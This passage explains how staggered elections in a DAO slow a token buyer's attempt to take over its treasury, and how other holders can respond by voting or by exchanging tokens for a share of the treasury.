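The buyer then tries to win elections. Winning the first gives the buyer at most three seats, enough to block rule changes but not to approve a payment. Winning a second four months later could bring the total to five and give the buyer control of the treasury. The staggered elections therefore lengthen an attack that could take a week to at least four months, during which the buyer has to keep the tokens and the other holders can see what is happening.

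The other token holders can respond by voting in larger numbers. The DAO could also let them exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury, worth $2 a token in this example. If everyone else left, the buyer's 600,000 tokens would control only about $1.2 million, much less than they cost. But a false rumour could also prompt holders to cash out and empty the treasury.

The design cannot protect the other holders if they neither vote nor leave. A buyer who keeps a majority for months and wins every election has become a legitimate new owner under the DAO's own rules.
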